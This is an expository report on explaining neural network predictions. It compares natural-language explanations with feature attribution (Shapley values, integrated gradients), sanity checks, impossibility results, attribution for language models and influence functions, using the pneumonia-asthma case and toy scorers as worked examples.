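# Explaining neural network predictions in natural language, compared with explanations by features, training data, concepts and surrogate models

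## What it means to explain a neural network's prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a patient's test results, into a prediction. It uses a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure derives from examples. Explaining a prediction means telling a person, in terms they can follow, why the network returned that output for that input. A loan applicant wants an explanation that justifies the decision, a doctor wants one that shows when to rely on the system, and a developer wants one that helps find faults to repair. The field that studies this problem is called explainability or interpretability, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

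A network that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death is small enough to show all the parts. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained one on hospital records that describe each patient by 46 findings. Call the list of a patient's findings x: age, temperature, a 1 or a 0 for asthma, and so on. The network passes x through two layers of 512 units each. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and puts zero in place of a negative result. With the weights of a layer gathered in a grid W and its constants in a list b, the whole computation is

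a₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

a₂ = max(0, W₂a₁ + b₂)

s = w₃·a₂ + b₃

The lists a₁ and a₂ are activations, the numbers that a network computes at an internal layer while it processes an input. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the final score s into a probability of death, which is the prediction. Networks that process text work in broadly the same way, but they first replace each token (a word or a piece of a word) with a list of numbers, and their layers are more complex.

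Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time so that the predictions for known cases move towards the recorded outcomes. With 46 inputs, this network ends up with about 286,000 weights. Anyone who has them can recompute any prediction, but doing so won't help them understand it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) makes the same point about networks in general, that the full chain of functions accounts for every prediction but is of no use to a human. An explanation has to leave out almost all of this detail, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what it can leave out and still be true.

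### Why accuracy does not settle whether to trust a network

A network with a good record on test cases may still need explaining. The standard example also concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s a large project compared methods for predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In one of the comparisons, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Gregory Cooper and colleagues built eight models on 9,847 patient cases and tested them on 4,352 more.

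*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up one weighted term per finding. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. On another dataset the networks led by only about 0.02. Despite the networks' higher accuracy, the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

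The reason came from another method in the comparison, which learned readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But using the rule to decide whom to send home would be dangerous, because asthmatics are at much higher risk without that treatment.

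Testing the model on held-out patients cannot reveal this fault. Those patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model scores better if it predicts a lower risk for asthmatics. Its predictions are accurate for patients who were treated, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen without treatment.

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, but nobody in the project looked into the networks and found it there. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked it up, the networks "certainly" had too. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) weakened this to "probably". Later accounts, including Camburu's, say that the network relied on a misleading correlation, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The inference is still a good one, because logistic regression, trained on the same records, had also given asthma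 a weight that lowered the predicted risk. But in logistic regression, a developer could see that weight and change its sign.

The asthma pattern alone would not have ruled out the networks, because the researchers knew several ways to fix it, such as deleting the asthma finding or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that the rules had not revealed. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found some support for this worry when they returned to the records of 14,199 patients with a more accurate kind of readable model. They saw the asthma pattern again and two that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspect that early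 and aggressive care explains these patterns too.

### How methods of explanation differ

The target model is the network whose prediction needs explaining. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that explains the target model after training, without changing it. A self-explaining model outputs an explanation together with its prediction. Camburu describes it as having two connected parts, a predictor and an explanation generator, which developers generally train jointly.

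Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that a post-hoc method cannot harm the target model's accuracy and can be used after something has gone wrong, which matters in court or in a bank's audit. The objection is that a network not designed to be explained may not be explainable, and the method will produce an explanation anyway. Building the explanation into the model can lower or raise its accuracy. Camburu cites a sentiment classifier that lost no accuracy this way and a system for answering commonsense questions that gained some, while other studies have found losses.

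Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation from inside the model is not necessarily truer, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs some words of a text more heavily than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether the weights show what drives the prediction.

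Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a model gave a particular patient a 30 per cent risk of death. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as how the predicted risk rises with age. Neither can easily replace the other. Tan and colleagues note that reading many local explanations takes people a lot of time, and that it is unclear whether the explanations form a consistent picture. Camburu doubts that a readable global description can capture every irregularity of a network, so the description may be wrong about a single case.

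Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. White-box methods also use the internals: the weights, the activations, or the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. Black-box methods work on a model that a company keeps behind an interface, but they can't distinguish between different inner workings that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example of two sorting programs, which can return identical lists for every input while taking entirely different steps.

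Explanations come in many forms, and five of them matter most here.

| Kind of explanation | What the reader receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each part of the input | How much did this word, pixel or test result contribute to the prediction? |
| Training examples | A ranking of examples from the training data | Which examples moved the model towards this prediction, or away from it? |
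| Concepts | A score for a human concept, such as stripes | How much does this concept matter when the model predicts this class? |
| Surrogate model | A small model that a person can read | What simpler procedure gives nearly the same outputs? |
| Natural language explanation | One or more ordinary sentences | What reasons can be given in words for this prediction? |

Natural language, in the last row of the table, is a different kind of category from the others. Lyu and colleagues distinguish the unit of an explanation (what it is about) from its form (how it is presented to the reader). Input features, training examples and concepts are units, while natural language is a form that can describe any of them. For example, "the review is positive because it contains the word *nice*" is a claim about a feature. A sentence can also describe something the other four kinds of explanation cannot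 express, such as a step in an argument. However, Madsen and colleagues expect more abstract kinds of explanation to be easier for people to understand but less closely tied to what the model does.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, plausible or correct, which are three separate properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what led the model to its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for distinguishing strictly between faithfulness and plausibility. Camburu adds correctness, which means that the explanation gives a sound argument for the task. In her example, a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If a woman is walking her dog in the park, then a person is in the park,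 because a woman is a person and walking in the park implies being there. This argument is sound, so it is a correct explanation even if the system has never used it.

An invented example shows each property without the other two. A game show hides a prize behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with nothing behind it. The host then offers to let the contestant swap to the other closed door. Swapping wins two times in three. Suppose a network that answers quiz questions returns "swap" only because the question contains the word "host", and most training questions with that word had the same answer.

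If a network recommends swapping doors in the Monty Hall problem because the question contains the word *host*, then saying so is a faithful explanation. But it gives no reason to swap, and hardly anyone would find it convincing. The argument "The first door hides the prize one time in three, so the remaining door hides it the other two times" is correct, but it doesn't describe what happened in the network, and many people don't believe it when they first hear it. "First guesses are hasty, and second ones are better considered" may persuade people, but it is a bad argument, because reflection gives the contestant no information about the doors. It doesn't describe what happened in the network either.

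A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. If it is convincing but false, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that one common way to produce such explanations is to train a text generator on explanations written by humans. This training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons, whether or not they describe the computation behind the prediction. Camburu adds that an unfaithful explanation can also turn people against a reliable model.

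Human approval cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell by looking whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on.

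Rejecting an explanation because it looks absurd is also a mistake. Lyu and colleagues point out that an implausible explanation may misdescribe the model, or the model may really work in that odd way. Doctors would think "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" was wrong. But if the pneumonia networks had learned the asthma pattern, that explanation would have been accurate and especially useful. A method tuned to please its readers would tend to leave it out.

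Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. Researchers mostly define it by the test they use, such as simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation can meet a strict yes-or-no standard, because every explanation is an approximation and will fail somewhere. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems right, though it leaves open how much faithfulness a judge or a doctor needs.

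### A toy scorer whose rules are known

Checking faithfulness is hard mainly because nobody knows the true reasons behind a trained network's prediction. Camburu gets round this with a made-up model so simple that its reasons are in plain view. It reads a film review and returns a score between −1 (most negative) and 1 (most positive), where 0 is neutral and a difference of 0.1 counts as significant. It goes through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

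1. If the text contains "very good", return 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

She applies it to two sentences. The scorer returns 0.7 for "The movie was good, it was actually nice." and 0.9 for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good."

This report later uses the scorer to test several kinds of explanation, because anyone can check a method's explanation against the four rules. The scorer is not a neural network, so a method that explains it well may still fail on one. But if a method explains even these two sentences incorrectly, there is little reason to believe its explanation of a network with 286,000 weights.

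## Explaining by parts of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, called a feature, a score for its contribution to one prediction. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In 2020, Camburu described explanations by input features as the most widespread kind.

Most methods require the scores to add up to something definite. Write f for the target model, x for the input, and b for the baseline input, a reference input that is meant to carry no information, such as a black image. The additivity condition on the scores φ₁ to φₙ is

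φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b)

If a network predicts a 30 per cent risk of death for a patient and 10 per cent for the baseline patient, the scores for the patient's findings must add up to the difference of 20 points. This condition doesn't determine how much each finding contributes. In a model that just adds up weighted features, the obvious score for each feature is its weight times its difference from its baseline value. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so a method needs a rule for dividing their joint effects.

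### Shapley values

The best-known rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. To explain a prediction, treat the features as players and the output as the winnings. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and write down how much the output changes when each one arrives. Then do the same for every possible order and take each feature's average. As a formula,

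φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output when only those features are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Several earlier methods had already applied this formula to predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that it gives the only additive scores with all three of the properties they called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores and the baseline output add up exactly to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to the output in one model as in another, whichever other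 features are present, its score in the first model is not lower than in the second.

The four-rule review scorer is small enough to do this by hand. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", only "good" and "nice" affect the output. If "nice" is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.7, and "good" then adds nothing. If "good" is added first, it raises the output to 0.6, and "nice" adds the remaining 0.1. The averages over the two orders are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", which sum to the prediction of 0.7.

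"The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." has three words that matter and therefore six orders.

| Order of arrival | "very" adds | "good" adds | "nice" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| good, very, nice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| nice, good, very | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
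| Average | 0.117 | 0.417 | 0.367 |

The computation needed to calculate Shapley values exactly doubles with every extra feature. The pneumonia network has 46 inputs, so an exact calculation would need its output for about 70 trillion combinations of them. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, and many people now use that name for Shapley values in general.

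f(S) is harder to define when the model can't run with parts missing. The toy scorer can score a review with a word deleted, but the pneumonia network needs all 46 numbers. Lundberg and Lee fill the gaps by averaging the output over values that the missing features might have, given the ones that are present. To make this practical, they often assume that features vary independently, so the average can include patients who could not exist, such as pregnant men. Their proof that the scores are unique assumes that a method of filling the gaps has already been chosen. Two analysts who choose different methods can get different Shapley values for the same patient and network, and both sets of values satisfy the three properties.

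### Minimal sufficient subsets

Other methods return a set of features without scores. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that leads the model to the same, or nearly the same, prediction when all other features are missing, while no smaller part of the set does. For the first review the subset is {"nice"}, and for the second it is {"very", "good"}.

The two methods really disagree on the second review. "Nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very", yet the subset includes "very" and leaves out "nice". Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* that both answers are right. The subset describes only the full review, which contains "very good", so the scorer returned 0.9 without reaching the rule for "nice". The Shapley values also take into account all the shortened versions of the review. Without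 "good", the scorer uses the rule for "nice" and still returns 0.7, whereas "very" on its own adds nothing to the score. Camburu and colleagues point out that researchers had nevertheless compared the two kinds of method on the same test data, as though each prediction had a single correct list of important features.

Neither answer shows that the scorer applies its rules in order. A different scorer, which adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", would produce the same values of 0.4 and 0.3 for the first review, although it needs both words to reach 0.7. The subset distinguishes these two scorers, but it can't distinguish the original from one that responds only to "nice". Together, the two explanations show that "nice" is enough here and that "good" would affect the score if "nice" were absent.

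Even then, the order of the rules stays hidden. In this scorer, an earlier rule always returns a higher number than a later one. A program that looked up every phrase and returned the highest score it found, with no order of precedence, would give the same output for every possible review, so no black-box method can distinguish the two programs.

Camburu and colleagues also made up scorers for beer reviews, which cause more problems for these explanations. One adds up separate scores for appearance, smell and taste. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." it adds 1, 0.6 and −0.6 and returns 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, which leaves out smell and taste because their scores cancel out. The Shapley values include both, but the value is 0.15 for "smell" and 0.03 for "taste", even though the scorer treats the two aspects alike.

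Another of these scorers rates only the smell, and attaches each opinion word to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer. It returns −0.3 for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." because of the word "peculiar". Yet the Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", because hiding "Tastes" makes the scorer attach "horrible" to "smell", and the score drops to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets its high value for preventing a mistake that the scorer would make only when words are hidden. Sufficient subsets can have the same problem. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." the second "amazing" forms a sufficient subset with "Tastes" for a scorer that rates taste, although on the full review that scorer applies it to the smell.

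### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Removing features one by one is slow for an image with thousands of pixels. Computing the gradient is much faster, because one pass back through the network gives it for every pixel. But the gradient can be zero for a feature that affected the output. For example, if a network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from its only input x, its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. The whole rise is due to x, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the curve is flat there.

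Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves all features in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The scores satisfy the additivity condition exactly, apart from rounding. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of its exact value.

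The researchers used these scores to find problems in two networks. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the name "charles" had become a trigger for yes-or-no questions. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a fault in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

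The result depends on the baseline. For example, suppose a model multiplies two numbers, f = x₁ × x₂, and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁.

With the baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 2, so its score is 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its score is also 3.

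With the baseline (0, 3), only x₁ changes, so the score of x₂ is 0. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 3 along the whole path, so the score of x₁ is 2 × 3 = 6.

Both baselines have an output of 0, and both sets of scores add up to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero that also conveys a complete absence of signal. Both (0, 0) and (0, 3) meet the first condition, and the second is often hard to apply. With a black image as the baseline, which seems empty enough, any black pixel in the photograph is the same as in the baseline and so scores exactly zero, even if the network needs it to recognise a black cat. For a patient, it is not clear what an absence of signal would be. An average patient and a healthy one are both sensible references, and they lead to different explanations.

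Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, because the output equals that number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are one half each, because the output stays at 0 unless both numbers are changed from their baseline values to their input values. The researchers call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

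The original argument for integrated gradients was that basic principles single it out. One of these principles is that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores, however differently they compute it. Other researchers found counterexamples to the claim of uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of principles that do single it out among methods of its kind, but these don't help a user choose a baseline.

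### Randomisation checks

People often judge attributions for images by eye. A program colours the pixels with high scores to make a saliency map, and if the colour falls on the bird, the map looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging by eye is unreliable.

The main check in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, the paper compared the new saliency map with the original. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. The paper ran the check on a large image classifier and on smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothes.

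Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps produced by the plain gradient and by Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values while working backward through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

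Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible in the map after several layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation with the original map, with the signs of the scores included, fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The outline probably remained because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which keeps the image visible whatever the gradients are. Someone who looked only at the map could mistake it for a sensible explanation, even though the network had lost what it learned in training.

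In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels, with more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

The weight check is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to a newer type of image network. The check can only rule methods out. If a method passes, its scores depend on the weights, but they could still be a poor description of what the weights do.

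### What a user can infer from the scores

People usually want an attribution to help answer a further question. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a developer whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about how the output would change if one feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods cannot guarantee a better answer to such questions than a random guess.

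The class consists of methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores satisfy the additivity condition for every model, with an average over baseline inputs if the method uses more than one. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

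The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of values the user is asking about. If the training data serve as the baseline, one example outside that range is enough. The theorem also assumes that the target model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

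Two models with one feature, x, show why the guarantee fails. The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. Model A returns x. Model B rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at the input. Both models' outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the family has both. As a result, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a detection rate higher than its worst-case false alarm rate.

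This is a worst case, and a trained network might behave better than model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and drew 20 test examples at random. They then changed each feature's value slightly and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other methods that stay near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

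Some questions about a model's behaviour can still be answered despite the theorem. Most methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, almost by definition. A user who knows exactly which effect to look for can test for it directly by changing the feature and running the network again. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90 per cent of the real effects with no false alarms.

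The scores are also still a valid way to divide the difference between this output and the baseline output, which is what they are defined to do, but few loan applicants ask how to divide that difference. The mistake in practice is to read a score of zero as "this feature makes no difference" or a positive score as "more of this would raise the output". Bilodeau and colleagues quote a published study of clinical trials that drew the first conclusion about its eligibility criteria.

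Their theorem covers features that vary over a continuous range. They expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, which would exclude a word that is either present or deleted. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, describes a different problem, which arises when two features carry much the same information. Equally good models may then rely on the two features to different degrees, and according to the preprint, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

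### Attribution for large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. An attribution method for such a model scores the tokens or sentences of the prompt. Researchers mostly test these methods by deleting the highest-scoring parts and measuring how much the output changes.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports some of the clearest gains on this kind of test. The method traces influence through the text the model has already generated as well as directly from the prompt. The researchers added it to five existing attribution methods and tested the results with two deletion measures. They used 500 examples from two datasets and two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, each with about eight billion weights. The addition improved the result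 in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average and 30 per cent at most. On mathematical problems, with two smaller models included, the average gain was 16 per cent. These figures only compare methods with one another, so they don't show how close any of them comes to a true account of the model.

Deletion tests also have faults, one of which is that a language model can do without the deleted text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed the sentences each method had selected and had the model write its answer again. The damage was limited for every method, because the model could produce plausible text from what it had learned in training. Deleting a sentence may therefore change the answer little, even if that sentence shaped the original.

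Faithfulness tests can also mislead when methods remove different amounts of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can score better merely because the altered prompt keeps more information. It therefore compares all methods at the same retention rate.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys faithfulness tests, including one that checks whether the scores satisfy the additivity condition. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy it automatically, so passing this test is not evidence that their scores are faithful.

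A more direct approach is to change something inside the model and see whether the scores predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this by strengthening or weakening each of 116 internal features and comparing the effect with the feature's score. These features are patterns in a language model's activations, not words in the prompt. Importance scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated weakly, though better than chance, with the importance found by intervention (0.26 to 0.28). The scores did not reliably predict whether a pattern pushed the output up or down. The weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for internal patterns may behave differently from scores for words, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts.

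All these tests share a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues had already noticed in 2017. When deleting part of an input changes the output, that part may have mattered, or the network may be producing unreliable output because the altered input is unlike anything in its training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated margin and that the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Most models people want to explain were not trained on such inputs, so the definition is more useful for designing new models than for checking existing ones.

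### How parts combine, and what is absent

A reader can learn from a list of scores which parts of the input the model was sensitive to, if they know which baseline and removals the method used. If "charles" scores highly in a question about basketball players, a developer can start by examining that word. But the list gives only one number for each part, so it can't show relations between parts. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they did not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

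The multiplication example shows the loss. At (2, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), the models x₁ × x₂ and 1.5x₁ + x₂ both return 6, and both inputs score 3 in each model. If x₁ is set to 0, however, the first model returns 0 and the second returns 3. The scores therefore don't show whether a model needs both inputs to be nonzero to return a nonzero output.

Absence is just as hard to express. For the review "The movie was long." the toy scorer returns 0 because the review contains none of its phrases. Every word in the review scores zero, and the phrases that would have changed the result can't appear in the list, since missingness gives them zero too. A table of patient findings handles absence a little better, because it records the absence of asthma as a 0, which can get a nonzero score if the baseline differs from it. But the pneumonia network's inputs did not include the intensive care that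 asthmatic patients received. Even if the most accurate attribution possible showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, a doctor would still have to know about the intensive care to see why that was dangerous.

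## Explaining by training examples

A network learns its weights from training examples, so another way to explain a prediction is to identify the examples that influenced it. An example's influence is how the prediction would change if the network were trained without it. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by deleting the example, training the network again and comparing the two predictions.

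Few people have the computing power to retrain a network without each training example in turn. In the pneumonia project, measuring the effect of every patient this way would take 9,847 training runs. A single comparison is also unreliable, because training starts from random weights and two runs on the same data produce slightly different networks. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that measured the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of a small language model. It took 2,550 training runs, because the researchers repeated every comparison from 50 random starts.

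### Similar examples and matching text

Searching the training data for examples that resemble the input takes much less computation. Researchers have tested whether such examples help people judge a prediction, but resemblance doesn't show what the prediction depended on. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, demonstrate this with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s made the classifier less confident that a new image of a 7 was a 7, but a method that only compares pixels counts every training 7 as support.

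Matching text is one way to find training examples that resemble a language model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for long stretches of the output that occur there word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them. An alphabetical index of every position in the training text keeps the search fast.

A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without that document, since the same phrase may occur in thousands of others. A document can also shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a language model's answers to moral questions. About 86 per cent of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision itself. The low share is not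 surprising, since decisions are probably short, but it means that the matches do little to explain why the model decided as it did.

Exact matching can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but in passages longer than 15 tokens the new names broke up the matches, and the true source no longer ranked first.

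### The influence function

Koh and Liang use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing a training example, which avoids retraining the model. An influence function is a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model changes when one example is given slightly more or less weight.

Training tries to lower the loss, a number that is large when predictions for known cases are wrong. Write θ for the list of all the network's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and n for the number of training examples. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible:

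R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

If one example z counts more by a small amount ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/n removes the example from the sum. The derivation describes how the best weights change as ε moves away from zero. ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights.

1. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the new best weights satisfy ∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0.
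2. At the old best weights, ∇R was zero. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, ∇R changes from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the average loss.
3. Therefore HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. When the weights move by Δ, the loss on a test example changes by about ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · Δ.

Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

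If the result is positive, removing z would make the test prediction worse, so z helped. If it is negative, z did harm.

The Hessian, H, is a matrix with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the slope of the loss along one weight changes as another weight moves. Together they describe how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Removing one example moves the weights only a little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples constrain them, and further in directions where the loss is almost flat and few other examples do. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this difference.

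For the pneumonia network, with its 286,000 weights, the full grid would have about 82 billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) in many small steps. They do this slow calculation only once for each prediction, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

### Removing one number from a mean

The smallest possible model has a single weight, θ, and estimates one number from the examples 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its loss on an example z is L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4.

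The gradient of the loss on the example 10 is θ̂ − 10 = −6. The slope of the average loss rises by 1 for each unit that θ rises, so the Hessian is 1. The formula for the change in the weight gives Δ ≈ −ε × (−6) = 6ε. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the estimate should change by −1.5. But the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the estimate actually falls from 4 to 2, a change of −2.

The estimate of −1.5 differs from the true change of −2 because the formula uses a Hessian that still includes the example 10. All four examples contribute equally to the curvature, so removing one lowers it from 1 to 3/4, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives exactly −2. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this correction at an intermediate step, then drops it because it becomes negligible when ε is small.

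For a mean of n numbers, the influence formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change from removing one example. The estimate is 25 per cent too small with four examples, but only 0.01 per cent with 10,000. Because the factor is the same for every example, the formula ranks them correctly even when n is small.

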